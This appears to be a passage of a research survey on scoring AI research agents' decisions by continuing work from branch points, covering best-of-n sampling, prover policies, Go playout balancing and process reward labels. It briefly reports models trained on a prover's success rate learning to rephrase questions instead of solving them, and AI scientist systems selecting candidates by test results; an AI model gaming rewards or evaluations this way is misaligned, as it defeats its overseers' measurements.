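A reference stronger than today's agents may soon be weaker than the agents under test. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May 2026, Claude Opus 5 on 24 July and Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September (Maier, 2026, *Both Columns, One Vendor*). TasteVal's Coder was therefore two releases behind when the benchmark appeared, and its best Researcher was a newer model than its Coder. In full takeover, an outdated reference can distort scores in the same way as the old recordings behind Taste-Bench's research questions.

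Jaffe and Sherburn expect that updating the Coder could raise performance substantially. But an update would also make new scores hard to compare with old ones, since a rise could come from a better Researcher or a better Coder. An evaluator who changes the reference agent should score some of the same decision points with both the old agent and the new one.

TasteVal does something similar with the runs it compares models against. The experts' runs are poorly suited to measuring much weaker or stronger models, so the researchers also use GPT-4 and Claude Opus 5 as standards. They compare each model with the standard closest to it in time, then convert the result to the human scale using models that can be measured against both of two neighbouring standards. The conversion factor varied up to ninefold between tasks, so they estimated it separately for each task. For continuing agents, even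 a separate factor for each task may not be enough, because no factor can make the rankings match if the old and new reference agents rank research directions differently.

A hosted model may also change without notice. Maier argues that a seller can adjust a model's quality through a control hidden from customers. If that happened partway through a series of rollouts, the continuation policy would change while its name stayed the same. Evaluators can avoid this by using a model whose weights they can store, although it may be weaker than the best hosted models, or they can check for changes by regularly repeating a few old rollouts and comparing the results.

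### Prior knowledge and matching styles

A reference agent may have already seen the answer. If it has read the paper that introduced a successful training objective for PFDelta, it can follow the published recipe when the evaluator forces that direction. It would have no recipe for an equally good objective that nobody has published, so the score would favour the published one because of what the agent remembers. The problem is worst for tests built from well-known projects, where the better direction is also the one with the most instructions available.

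Jaffe and Sherburn guard against this by writing new tasks, checking that no solutions exist online and keeping the tasks secret. Lyu and colleagues turn off web search and give agents complete code for strong existing methods, so an agent gains little from having memorized one. An evaluator could adapt the second approach by giving the reference agent equally detailed instructions for both directions. This would reduce the published direction's advantage, although the agent might still have memorized which settings work.

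A reference may also suit the working style of some agents better than others. In TasteVal, screening rejected an average of 5.6 experiments per run in the best human attempts, compared with 0.5 for Claude Opus 5.5. Three-quarters of the rejections of human proposals were for missing details, and across all human runs the rejection rate was 69 percent lower in the last 10 GPU-hours than in the first 10. People evidently had to learn how to write for the Coder. Rejected proposals used no GPU time, so they did not directly affect the compute multiplier, but they took up the experts' time and attention.

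Claude models may have an advantage because the Coder is also a Claude model. They took three of the top four places in the table, but GPT-6 Astra came third, so another company's model can do well with a Claude Coder. Claude models may also be better researchers. Repeating some of the runs with a GPT model as the Coder would help separate these explanations. If the Claude models kept their lead, a match in style with the Coder would be a less likely reason for it.

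## What does best-of-n sampling measure?

Bringing in a stronger agent is one way to give a difficult direction a better chance. Best-of-n continuation can do it with the original agent, because only the best of n independent attempts counts. If Y₁, …, Yₙ are the results of the attempts, the branch value is

Qₙ(s, d) = E[max(Y₁, …, Yₙ)].

With n = 1, best-of-n sampling is ordinary self-continuation. As n grows, the score depends less on what the agent usually achieves and more on the best it can achieve.

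### How the number of attempts changes the order

Suppose each attempt independently succeeds with probability p. All n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal et al., 2024) gives the same formula for best-of-K policies, which it uses to score steps in mathematical reasoning.

In the A/B example, the agent that completes 80 percent of its steps finishes A with probability 0.80 and B with probability 0.107.

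| Attempts, n | Value of A | Value of B | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.32 | −0.48 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.61 | −0.35 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.87 | −0.13 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.10 | +0.10 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 2.51 | +1.51 |

B overtakes A at the fourth attempt, although the agent is no better at either direction than before. A is close to its maximum of 1 after two attempts, while B keeps rising.

A larger n therefore lets more ambitious directions win. For this agent, with one attempt, a direction worth 3 beats A only if it takes at most 5 steps. The limit rises to 10 steps with four attempts and 16 with sixteen. An evaluator could pick n afterwards to favour either direction, so it is better to fix n beforehand, ideally at the number of attempts the laboratory would really make.

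An evaluator doesn't need a fresh batch of n runs for every estimate. *MLE-bench* (2024) averages over every possible group of n runs from a larger set of N. If c of the N runs succeeded, the estimate is

1 − C(N − c, n) / C(N, n),

where C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n runs from N. With two successes in eight runs, the estimated chance of at least one success in four attempts is 1 − 15/70, or about 0.79. Putting the observed rate of 0.25 into the simpler formula gives 0.68, and that shortcut is too low on average.

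### A preference for spread

Most research results are graded, and then the best of several attempts depends on how widely the results vary. If they follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ, the expected best of n is m + cₙσ. The factor cₙ is 0 for one attempt, about 0.56 for two, 1.03 for four and 1.77 for sixteen. The decision score is then

(m_d − m_d′) + cₙ(σ_d − σ_d′).

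Suppose that tuning cuts the loss on PFDelta by 20 percent on average, with a standard deviation of 2 points, and a new objective cuts it by 15 percent on average, with a standard deviation of 10. If results are normally distributed, the new objective's expected best result is 5 points worse than tuning's with one attempt each, about 3 points better with four and about 9 points better with sixteen. Real results may not be normal. The four PFDelta runs, for example, formed two clusters.

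This preference suits research that needs only one good result. A laboratory that finds a proof, a faster program or a better training recipe can keep it, and the failed attempts use up only time and computing power. The preference is a poor fit if the laboratory can make only one attempt or if a failure does damage. It is also wrong for studies that estimate a quantity, such as the size of an effect, because the highest of sixteen estimates is usually too high.

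Part of the spread can be measurement noise. If measurements are noisier for one direction, its best attempt will look better for that reason alone. Retesting the best attempt on fresh data removes this advantage.

The same arithmetic applies to TasteVal's human baseline. If two equally skilled experts attempt a task and their results are normally distributed, taking the better attempt would put the baseline about 0.56 standard deviations above their average.

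*Fork-and-Flush* (Cai, Ziakas and colleagues, 2026) studied when an agent's results vary most. Research tasks were too expensive, so the study gave three Qwen3.5 models logic puzzles with 10 to 100,000 variables, where the aim is to satisfy as many conditions as possible. Results varied little on trivial or hopeless puzzles, and most when the model closed about half of the gap between random guessing and a strong conventional solver. If the same is true of research, best-of-n adds most to directions at the edge of an agent's ability.

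### Rare successes and impossible ones

Repeated attempts help an agent only if p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is above zero. With p = 0.01, an 80 percent chance of at least one success takes 161 attempts. In *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025), a test of competitive programming, ten attempts per problem raised o4-mini's rating from 1793 to 2334, but its pass rate on the hard problems stayed at zero.

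A short series of failures cannot show whether an agent succeeds rarely or never. Ten failures in a row are consistent with a success rate as high as 26 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. In ResearchGym, the GPT-5 agent failed in its single run with the data-generator idea, so it may build a working generator rarely or never. If it succeeds rarely, more attempts would help, but if it never succeeds, the direction needs a more capable agent or better tools.

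### Recognising the best attempt

The formula assumes that someone can tell which attempt succeeded. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives what happens when the selector makes mistakes. Suppose it accepts every success, wrongly accepts a fraction f of the failures, and then picks at random among the accepted attempts. Each attempt is accepted with probability s = p + f(1 − p), and the chance of ending up with a success is

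(p/s) × [1 − (1 − s)^n].

This cannot exceed p/s, however large n becomes. If the selector wrongly accepts one failure in ten, B is worth 0.96 with four attempts and A is worth 0.97, so A keeps its lead. The upper limit on B's value falls from 3 under perfect selection to 1.64, while A's falls only from 1 to 0.98. The selector's mistakes lower B's value more because B, the ambitious direction, produces more failures for the selector to accept.

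*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found the same kind of ceiling in coding tasks whose tests miss some errors. When wrong answers were penalized, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

The losses can be large outside research. Iyengar examined a set of mathematics problems on which a small model made many attempts at each problem. At least one attempt was correct for 98 percent of the problems, but a majority vote chose a correct answer for only about 43 percent. In *TRACE* (2026), search agents made 16 attempts at each question. At least one attempt was correct 90.9 percent of the time, while a trained selector chose a correct answer 78.6 percent of the time and a majority vote did so 75.5 percent of the time.

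Selection is easier when a research task has a numerical score. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) built a research agent whose candidate programs are all scored on the same data, with the answers hidden from the agent. In 30 machine-learning competitions, its final choice after 24 hours ranked about 4 percentile points below the best candidate it had found. Without such a score, an agent may have to run small trials before choosing. *AI Research Preference Models* (2026) reports that an agent that ran such trials chose correctly 78.5 percent of the time with five minutes for trials and 84.0 percent with four hours.

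An evaluator can find the best attempt by grading every rollout on the hidden test, but the laboratory using the agent cannot do this. To estimate what the laboratory would get, the evaluator should select an attempt using separate validation data and report its test result. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) found that two AI scientist systems tended to pick candidates with good test results even when the training and validation results favoured others.

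### Attempts that fail together

The success formula, 1 − (1 − p)^n, requires the success rate p of the branch in question. Using the average rate across many projects overstates the overall chance of success when the rates differ. Suppose p is 0.2 in half of the projects and 0 in the other half. The average is 0.1, so the formula gives a 0.34 chance of success in four attempts, but the true figure is half of 1 − 0.8^4, or 0.30. With unlimited attempts, the formula would give a chance of 1, even though half of the projects would still fail.

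Iyengar found a much larger gap on the mathematics problems. The small model solved 27 percent of them on average, so it would be expected to solve 96 percent within ten attempts if all were equally hard. The expected figure calculated from its success rate on each problem is only 61 percent, because it almost never solved 44 of the 128.

Attempts from the same decision point can also share a cause of failure. If the restored project contains a corrupted dataset that the agent never checks, all n attempts will fail.

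Copies of one agent also tend to have the same ideas. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) reports that parallel research agents without separate assignments kept building the same feature. Cai and colleagues suspected that old conversations contribute to this, so they tested periodically clearing an agent's conversation while keeping its files. On 11 tasks, with scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a single run averaged 0.45. Clearing the conversation raised the average to 0.55, periodically splitting into parallel copies raised it to 0.57, and doing both raised it to 0.71.

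To get more varied results, an evaluator could likewise clear the conversation before each attempt. But the conversation is part of the state at the decision point, so the score would then apply to a different starting state.

### Many short attempts or one long one

A best-of-n result needs a baseline with the same total budget, since n full attempts use n times the budget of one. As *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) points out, a gain that seems to come from a better design may come only from more search.

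TasteVal matches expert and model runs on GPU time but not on money. Jaffe and Sherburn put the average cost of a run at $9,123 for an expert and $282 for Claude Opus 5.5. For the price of one expert run, a laboratory could buy 32 model runs and keep the best.

If the total budget is fixed, each of the n attempts gets a share of it, which can reverse the method's tendency to favor ambitious directions. Suppose the agent in the A/B example has a budget of 20 steps. Two complete attempts at B are worth 0.61. One attempt with a second try at every failed step is worth the 1.99 calculated earlier, because the agent keeps its progress. Four attempts of five steps each are worth nothing, because B takes ten steps.

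Robotics experiments show the same effect. In *SEAR*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) had language models write control programs for simulated robots in either one two-hour session or three 40-minute sessions. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash typically had their first success within 40 minutes, and their best of three short sessions beat the long session by 1.6 and 2.8 percentage points. The other three models typically needed about an hour or more, and did 5 to 24 points worse when the time was split. Kimi K3 submitted a program in only 10 percent of its short sessions, compared with 68 percent of its long ones. Splitting the time would presumably also hurt a research direction that needs a long set-up.

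Research-agent evaluations have used best-of-n since at least 2024. That year, RE-Bench compared AI agents with human experts on machine-learning research tasks and let both divide their time among several attempts. Agents outperformed the experts when the total time was short but fell behind when it was long. In MLE-bench, agents built on GPT-4o and o1-preview won more medals with more attempts, but the total budget also increased.

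Cai and colleagues compared one long run with the best of four short runs, each given a quarter of the long run's budget, on 13 research and engineering tasks. The agents used GPT-5.6 Terra or GPT-5.5, and runs lasted from several hours to several days. The average score was 0.47 for the long run and 0.54 for the best of the four short runs. The short runs had the higher average on nine tasks, the lower on three, and tied on one.

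A mixture of the two did much better, at 0.78. Four agents start separately, and the one with the best score continues. After one-third of the budget, and again after two-thirds, four copies start from its files with empty conversations, and the best of the four continues. Later attempts therefore build on earlier work, whereas ordinary best-of-n discards everything in the losing attempts.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues also found that their agent did better when GPUs shared work. It ranked at the 76th percentile of human competitors after 72 hours when eight GPUs worked on a shared pool of programs, but only at the 65th when it used eight GPUs to make fresh attempts and kept the best. A single GPU that kept improving earlier programs reached the 64th percentile with an eighth of the computing power.

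Extending a single run also helps only up to a point. In ResearchGym, Garikaparthi and colleagues found that progress usually levelled off after about nine hours, and that agents spent much of the remaining time on retries and debugging. *From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026), which studies automated searches for control programs, found that runs of 10 to 20 rounds used a fixed budget better than single-round attempts or runs of 30 rounds.

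The best division may also change as models improve. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) split a fixed budget into up to ten attempts on five benchmarks in coding, mathematics, medicine and general knowledge. They counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded, which is equivalent to perfect selection among the attempts. On average, ten attempts beat one on every benchmark, by 3 to 28 percentage points, but newer models gained less. On 12 difficult mathematics problems, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. These tasks are not research projects, but the trend is a reason to repeat such comparisons with each new generation of agents.

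An evaluator cannot get the short attempts by cutting long runs short. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) gave a machine-learning agent different time limits with otherwise almost identical instructions. The agent's performance at the same elapsed time varied considerably with the limit, probably because it explores differently when it expects to have more time. The best of four three-hour attempts on PFDelta therefore has to come from runs in which the agent is told it has three hours.

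## Can the continuing agent be too strong or too weak to tell decisions apart?

If the continuing agent fails in every branch, all the branch values are zero, and if it succeeds in every branch, they are all at the maximum. In either case, known as a floor effect or a ceiling effect, the decision score is close to zero, although an agent of intermediate skill might find a large difference between the same two directions.

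### How the gap opens and closes

The effect is easy to see with best-of-n continuation, because increasing n strengthens the continuation without changing the agent. Suppose an agent solves a problem with probability 0.02 after one possible next step and 0.10 after another. The table applies the best-of-n formula to this pair and to a second pair with success rates of 0.20 and 0.50. The gaps are calculated before rounding.

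| Attempts, n | After the worse step (0.02) | After the better step (0.10) | Gap | Gap for the second pair (0.20 and 0.50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| 32 | 0.48 | 0.97 | 0.49 | less than 0.01 |
| 128 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.08 | less than 0.01 |

The gap for the first pair peaks at 0.55 with 19 attempts. With more attempts, the better step has little room to improve and the worse one catches up. The gap for the second pair peaks with only two attempts, so a continuation that suits one decision can be far too strong for another.

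When success rates are near 100 percent, a small gap between them can mean a large difference in the risk of failure. With 128 attempts, the agent fails about 8 percent of the time after the worse step and about once in 700,000 times after the better one. If a failure would be serious, the evaluator should also compare the failure rates.

When the continuing agent rarely succeeds, using only a few rollouts makes decisions even harder to tell apart. If the evaluator runs eight single attempts after each step of the first pair, there is a 37 percent chance that all sixteen fail and the score is exactly zero.

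A wider gap does not always take less computation to detect. An 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between 0.02 and 0.10 takes about 134 single attempts per step. Best of 4 takes about 33 groups of four, or almost as many attempts, and best of 32 takes about 300 attempts. A different agent that reached 0.08 and 0.34 in a single attempt would need only about 33 attempts. So switching to a more capable agent can save computation here, unlike grouping the same agent's attempts.

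### Prover policies

Setlur and colleagues brought this problem into the training of language models in 2024. They wanted to give a model feedback on every step of a mathematical solution. The model in training, the base policy, writes the steps. A second policy, the prover, tries to finish the solution from just before and just after each step, and the step earns the change in the prover's success rate. With π for the base policy and μ for the prover, this change is the advantage

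A^μ(s, a) = Q^μ(s, a) − V^μ(s),

where V^μ(s) is the prover's success rate before the step. The full reward is Q^π(s, a) + αA^μ(s, a), the base policy's own chance of success plus the prover's advantage with a weight of α.

The base policy makes a poor prover. On average, standard training already credits each step with the base policy's advantage, so adding it again only changes the size of the update. Counterfactual Rollout Replay used the agent's own continuations and still improved on standard training, but probably because its separate credit for each action was less noisy.

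A very strong prover fails because it doesn't need the base policy's help. It solves the problem equally often before and after the first step, so a useful step gets no reward, just like one that only restates the question. Rewarding the prover's success rate itself, instead of the change in it, was worse. Models trained that way with strong provers learned to rephrase the question and never solved it.

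The researchers varied the prover's strength smoothly in a toy task. A small network had to produce a string containing a hidden sequence of five numbers, and was rewarded only for the whole sequence. The prover's strength was the extra weight it gave to the correct next number. The network began by imitating a policy of strength 5. It reached perfect accuracy in 350 rounds with a prover of strength 10, while training on the final result alone was ineffective. Only provers with strengths between about 8 and 15 helped. Weaker ones rarely completed the sequence even from a good start, and stronger ones completed it from almost anywhere.

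Theorem 3.1 of the paper explains what a useful prover has to do. It gives a lower limit on how much one small training update improves the base policy, and the limit rises with two quantities:

- Distinguishability is the variance of the prover's advantages over the steps that the base policy might take, Var[A^μ(s, a)] with a drawn from π.
- Alignment is the average product of the two policies' advantages, E[A^μ(s, a) A^π(s, a)] over the same steps. It is negative if the prover tends to favour steps that are bad for the base policy.

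A good prover therefore separates the base policy's steps clearly without ranking them too differently from the base policy. If the base policy takes steps with success rates of 0.02 and 0.10 equally often, the variance in success rate is 0.0016 under its own continuation and 0.018 under best of 4, about eleven times as large. Alignment stays positive because extra attempts cannot reverse the order of the two steps when every correct answer is worth the same. They did reverse the order in the A/B example, where B is worth three times as much as A.

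The theorem assumes exact values are known, so Setlur and colleagues also tested the idea with a trained verifier, a model that predicts the prover's advantages. They used competition mathematics problems and Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. The verifier guided a search that repeatedly extends several partial solutions and keeps the most promising ones. With the 2B model as the base policy, a best-of-4 prover gave better results than best-of-2 or best-of-32 provers at every search size.

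In another test, the three models served as provers for one another. The 2B model did best with the 9B prover, and the 9B model with the 27B prover. The 27B model did better with the 9B prover than with itself as prover. This fits the idea that a prover can be too strong, but the 27B prover was also identical to the base policy, so it may have added too little new information. Testing an equally strong but different prover would have distinguished these explanations. The best-of-4 result is better evidence about strength because only the number of attempts changed.

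Weak provers also worked in reinforcement learning. The researchers trained the 2B and 9B models with either a 2B or a 9B prover, and the 2B prover worked better for both. The models being trained overtook their provers within a few updates and kept improving. Compared with rewarding only the final answer, the method raised accuracy by more than 7 percentage points and reached the same accuracy with about a sixth of the samples.

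### A later test with a small prover

In *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, Lee, Hong and Lee (2026) used the prover method as a baseline for their own method, which takes less compute. They had an 8B model generate eight completions from each step and a 1.5B mathematics model, acting as the prover, generate four more. They trained one verifier on the 8B model's success rates alone and another on those rates plus the prover's advantages.

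They tested both on ProcessBench, in which a verifier must find the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that there is none. The benchmark's F1 score, from 0 to 100, combines the verifier's accuracy on flawed solutions with its accuracy on flawless ones. The verifier with the prover averaged 36.6, compared with 27.7 for the one without it.

Part of this gain may come from the extra completions, since the prover version generated 2.4 times as many tokens. The two verifiers were also almost equally good at ranking correct steps above incorrect ones on the benchmark's competition problems (0.757 with the prover and 0.759 without, where 0.5 is chance). The experiment included no strong prover, so it supports using a small prover but doesn't show whether a large one would have been worse.

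Lee and colleagues left extremely difficult problems out of their training data because every step on them earned zero. This is sensible when plenty of other problems are available, but an evaluator of research decisions who did the same would drop many of the most ambitious projects.

### Improving an agent and measuring a decision

Setlur and colleagues ask which rewards make a model improve fastest. They argue that a step's reward should not mainly measure whether the step is correct or relevant, because a model may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to reach an answer. Someone evaluating a research decision instead wants to know how much the choice changes the result for a specified agent.

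Training and evaluation have different needs when a strong agent does equally well in both branches. A score of zero is useless for training because it gives the update no direction, but it tells an evaluator that the choice makes no difference when this agent carries on. Switching to a weaker agent might produce a large score, but that score would apply to a laboratory that uses the weaker agent. Choosing a continuation because it gives the widest gap would also exaggerate how much the decision matters in ordinary use.

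The alignment condition is also specific to training. The theorem compares the prover with the base policy because the update changes the base policy. A laboratory that wants to know which direction suits its strongest agent does not need that agent's scores to agree with those of the weaker agent that made the decision.

### Stronger players can be worse judges

Go programs had a similar problem years earlier. Like Tesauro and Galperin's backgammon program, a simple Go program picks the move that does best in many quick games, or playouts. Researchers had noticed that using a stronger player in the playouts could make the program weaker. *Monte-Carlo Simulation Balancing* (Silver and Tesauro, 2009) explained this by distinguishing strength from balance. A player is strong if its mistakes are small, and balanced if its mistakes cancel out on average, even when they are large.

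They illustrated the difference with an artificial two-player game, comparing two pairs of imperfect players. In the first pair, one player loses an average of 0.1 points per move through mistakes and the other loses 0.2. In the second pair, both lose an average of 0.5. Over 100 alternating moves, the first pair's result is off by about 50 × 0.1 = 5 points in favour of the better player. The second pair plays much worse, but its average result is accurate.

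The researchers then trained players for Go on a 5×5 board, some to win and others for balance. They gave each player two Elo ratings, one for when it chose moves directly and one for when a simple program used it to run 100 playouts per candidate move. On the Elo scale, a 200-point lead means winning about 75 percent of games.

| Player | Rating when playing directly | Rating of the program using its playouts |
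|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 0 | 1031 |
| Imitates an expert | 671 | 1107 |
| Trained to win, 20,000 games | 816 | 1234 |
| Trained to win, 100,000 games | 947 | 1159 |
| Trained for balance | 719 | 1367 |

Between 20,000 and 100,000 games of training, the player trained to win became 131 points stronger, but the program using its playouts became 75 points weaker. Silver and Tesauro suggest that the player had become too predictable, so its playouts no longer covered a representative range of games. The balanced player was 228 points weaker than the best direct player, but a program using its playouts was 208 points stronger than one using the direct player's. The pattern was similar on a 6×6 board.

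These boards are tiny, and the balanced players learned from a stronger program's evaluations. Huang, Coulom and Lin later showed in *Monte-Carlo simulation balancing applied to 9 × 9 Go* that the method also improves a state-of-the-art program on a larger board, without an outside expert.

In Go, one side's mistakes can offset the other's, but a research project usually has no opponent. As in Go, though, a stronger agent can give a less accurate decision score, because losses cancel only when they are equal in both branches. Suppose a direction is worth 5 points more than its alternative under ideal continuation. An agent that loses 10 points in both branches measures this difference correctly. A stronger agent that loses 7 points in the better branch and 1 in the other scores the better direction 1 point below its alternative. An evaluator should therefore check both how good an agent is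 overall and whether it handles the two directions about equally well.

### Learning from a poor reference

Chang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2015), in *Learning to Search Better than Your Teacher*, compared continuation policies directly. Their learner makes a sequence of choices, such as building the grammatical structure of a sentence word by word. During training, it tries each available action at a decision point, and a continuation policy then completes the sequence. This policy can be a reference policy, the learner itself, or a mixture that picks one of the two at random for each rollout.

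The main experiment was on dependency parsing, which identifies the word that each word in a sentence depends on. The optimal reference always leads to the best structure still available. The suboptimal one chooses well when the right action is obvious and arbitrarily otherwise, and the bad one always chooses arbitrarily. The table gives the percentage of words that the trained learner attached correctly when the learner itself had made the choices leading up to each decision point.

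| Reference policy | Reference completes | Mixture completes | Learner completes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 90.7 | 90.5 | 86.9 |
| Suboptimal | 87.1 | 90.2 | 86.8 |
| Bad | 75.8 | 89.4 | 87.5 |

An optimal reference worked well as the continuation policy, but a bad one did much worse than letting the learner finish. The mixture did well in all three cases. Chang and colleagues also prove that a learner can miss large improvements if a suboptimal reference completes every rollout. In their example, the reference finishes with a loss of 1 after one action and a very slightly higher loss after another. The learner picks the first action, although it could do far better by taking the second and then choosing differently from the reference.

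A poor continuation policy does no harm in some tasks. When a program labels each word in a sentence as a noun, verb and so on, and its score is the number of correct labels, any fixed continuation policy is as good as an optimal one, because its later mistakes lower the score by the same amount whichever label the program chooses now. Research decisions are rarely this independent, because an early choice of method affects most of the later work.

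Like the study of provers, these experiments measure how well the learner performs after training. They support using a mixture as a training signal. A mixed score is harder to use as a measurement, because the average of two branch values may equal neither value.

### Mathematical labels that depend on the completer

In mathematics, researchers can check what rollouts measure because people can judge whether each step is correct. To label steps automatically, researchers have a model, the completer, finish the solution several times from each step. They often use eight completions and count the step as correct if at least one reaches the known answer. The label may be wrong if a weak completer fails after a correct step or a capable one corrects a bad step.

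Zhang, Zheng and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen team compared three sources of labels in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025). They trained one verifier on rollout labels for 860,000 solutions, one on a 72B language model's judgments of the same solutions, and one on about 264,000 solutions labelled by people. The first three columns of results show how well each verifier found errors on ProcessBench. The last column shows average accuracy on seven other tests when the verifier picked one of eight complete solutions.

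| Source of labels | School problems, F1 | Hardest olympiad set, F1 | Average of four sets, F1 | Accuracy when picking a solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 74.0 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Language-model judge | 60.9 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Rollout labels were the best of the three on school problems and by far the worst on the hardest ones. A completer fails more often on hard problems, and the researchers also found that more solutions to those problems reached the right answer through flawed steps.

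The order reverses in the last column, although the differences are small. Rollouts estimate the chance of reaching the right answer, which is useful for picking a solution, whereas people label whether a step is correct, which is what ProcessBench tests.

The researchers then kept only the solutions for which the rollouts and the language-model judge agreed on where the first error was. About 40 percent remained, and a verifier trained on them did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all of the judge's labels.

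*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured both kinds of error with four completers on the 3,400 human-labelled solutions in ProcessBench. It also estimated how often each completer could solve each problem from scratch. Completers tended to place the first error too early on problems they rarely solved, because they failed even after sound steps. The more capable Qwen model placed it too late mainly on problems it usually solved, because it corrected the mistake. A Llama model's late placements were spread more evenly across easy and hard problems.

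*SCAN* corrects for the completer's strength by dividing its success rate after a step by its success rate on the whole problem, with a maximum of 1. If a completer solves a problem 60 percent of the time but succeeds only 30 percent of the time after a given step, the step's corrected value is 0.5. A weaker completer with rates of 30 and 15 percent gives the same value. *SCAN* also treats steps just before an apparent error more tolerantly. With both changes, a verifier trained on 101,000 solutions labelled by a 1.5B model scored 56.8 on ProcessBench, about the same as one trained on human labels.

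This correction would do little for a decision score. Both branches start from the same state, so the evaluator would divide both values by the same number, and their order would stay the same unless the maximum made them tie. The correction also cannot recover information when every completion fails.

Completers of similar size can disagree too. In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) had a 7B Qwen model and an 8B Llama model label the steps of 1,000 solutions from models that reason at length and often correct themselves. The two agreed on only 79 percent of the steps, and agreement fell as the solutions got longer. A research branch is much longer than any of these solutions, so its score may depend even more on the choice of agent, though this is an extrapolation.

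Using a larger completer doesn't solve the problem. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared rollout labels from seven Qwen models with human labels. Labels from the general-purpose models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters matched the human labels on 61, 61 and 63 percent of steps. The smaller models specialised in mathematics agreed slightly more often, at 65 to 67 percent, and a 7B version was no better than a 1.5B one. A larger model is less likely to fail after a sound step, but it presumably also repairs more bad steps.

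The researchers next had a language model read the successful completions and discount any that explicitly corrected the step being scored. For the general 7B model, this raised agreement with people from 61 to 68 percent, or to 71 percent with a larger model as judge. The filter can catch a flawed step that the completer corrected, but not a sound step after which the completer failed, because nothing in the failed completion's text shows that the step was sound.

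Xie and colleagues treat any dependence on the completer as noise, because a step is correct or incorrect no matter who continues. A branch value, however, depends on the continuation policy by definition. If a completer repairs a wrong step in seven of eight attempts, 0.875 is a fair estimate of its chance of success from that step, but not of the probability that the step is correct.

### Graded results in research

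All of this evidence comes from games, parsing and mathematics, and none of the studies varied the continuing agent in a research project. Research differs most in that its results usually have degrees, while most of these tasks end in a right or wrong answer or a win or loss. Suppose one direction on PFDelta cuts the loss by 45 percent and another by 50 percent. If a strong agent gets both to work, their results still differ by 5 percentage points. An evaluator that counted every cut above 40 percent as a success would create a ceiling, because both directions would get the same score.

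Some research tasks do have ceilings. Accuracy cannot exceed 100 percent, and several directions may lead a strong agent to the same best-known solution. A large budget makes this more likely because the agent has time to recover from a poor start. When the final results are equal, the evaluator can compare how much computation each branch needed to reach them, as TasteVal does for whole runs.

More often, the continuing agent is too weak. If an agent cannot get a new method to run, the project typically ends with its starting result or with no valid result. The GPT-5 agent in ResearchGym, for example, never got its data generator to work. If an evaluator had asked it to choose between two such generators, both branches would probably have failed and the decision score would have been about zero. That score would not be evidence that the two ideas are equally good, so the evaluator should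 report it as "this agent cannot tell them apart".

The two labelling errors from mathematics also do not carry over equally to research. In mathematics, a completer that repairs a wrong step still gets full marks for the right answer. In a research project with a fixed budget, an agent that spends three of its twelve hours undoing a bad direction has only nine left for useful work. The lost time will usually make the final result somewhat worse, so a rescued decision is less likely to look as good as a sound one. Graded results offer less protection against the opposite error, in which a sound direction fails because the agent cannot carry it out.

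With graded results, we also have to compare the gap between branches with the variation between runs. Suppose that when a weaker agent continues the work, two directions differ by 5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 10 in each branch. Detecting that difference reliably takes about 63 runs per branch. If the difference is only 3 points with a stronger agent but the standard deviation is also 3, about 16 runs per branch are enough, so the stronger agent is better at telling these directions apart despite the smaller gap.

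An evaluator can test candidate agents on a few decision points where the better direction is known, for example from a careful published comparison. If nearly all the runs in both branches end at the starting result, the evaluator needs a stronger agent or a larger budget. If they all end at the same high result, a finer measure or a smaller budget may reveal a difference. But an evaluator who wants to forecast what one particular agent will achieve with a given budget has to keep that agent and budget, and can only add runs or use a finer measure.

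## What can be learned when people carry on?

Human continuation estimates what a direction is worth to a laboratory where people do the rest of the work. Those people now usually have AI tools, so the continuation policy is often a person steering an agent. *Atria Dawn* (2026) reports what people who worked with agents recalled as the most serious difficulty in each of their tasks. In the 588 tasks with a recorded difficulty and response, human intervention got the work moving again 76 percent of the time, and the agent recovered by itself 23 percent. People mostly intervened by giving the agent information it lacked. They edited part of the work themselves in only 3.2 percent of cases and took it over in 0.7 percent.

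The value of a branch under human continuation therefore depends on the tools as well as the people.

### Forty-three research projects

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) reported the largest experiment of this kind in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*. They recruited 43 researchers, and each carried out one idea for a project on language models. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the other 24. Every idea was for a new prompting technique, on a topic such as social bias, coding or factual accuracy, and had to be feasible within three months. Experts had scored the ideas in an earlier study.

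Participants named the topics they preferred, then received a random idea from those topics without learning whether a person or a model had written it. Random assignment within those topics kept people within their expertise but stopped them from picking the ideas that looked best. Each participant had three months to run the experiments and write a four-page paper. They spent an average of 112.6 hours on a human idea and 93.7 hours on an AI idea.

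Participants could change experimental details but not the proposed method. They listed every change they wanted to make, and Si and colleagues checked the lists. Human ideas had 2.9 changes on average and AI ideas 3.1, usually to the datasets, models, metrics or wording of prompts. Another participant found an idea so vague that they had to invent the method, so the researchers ended and excluded that project.

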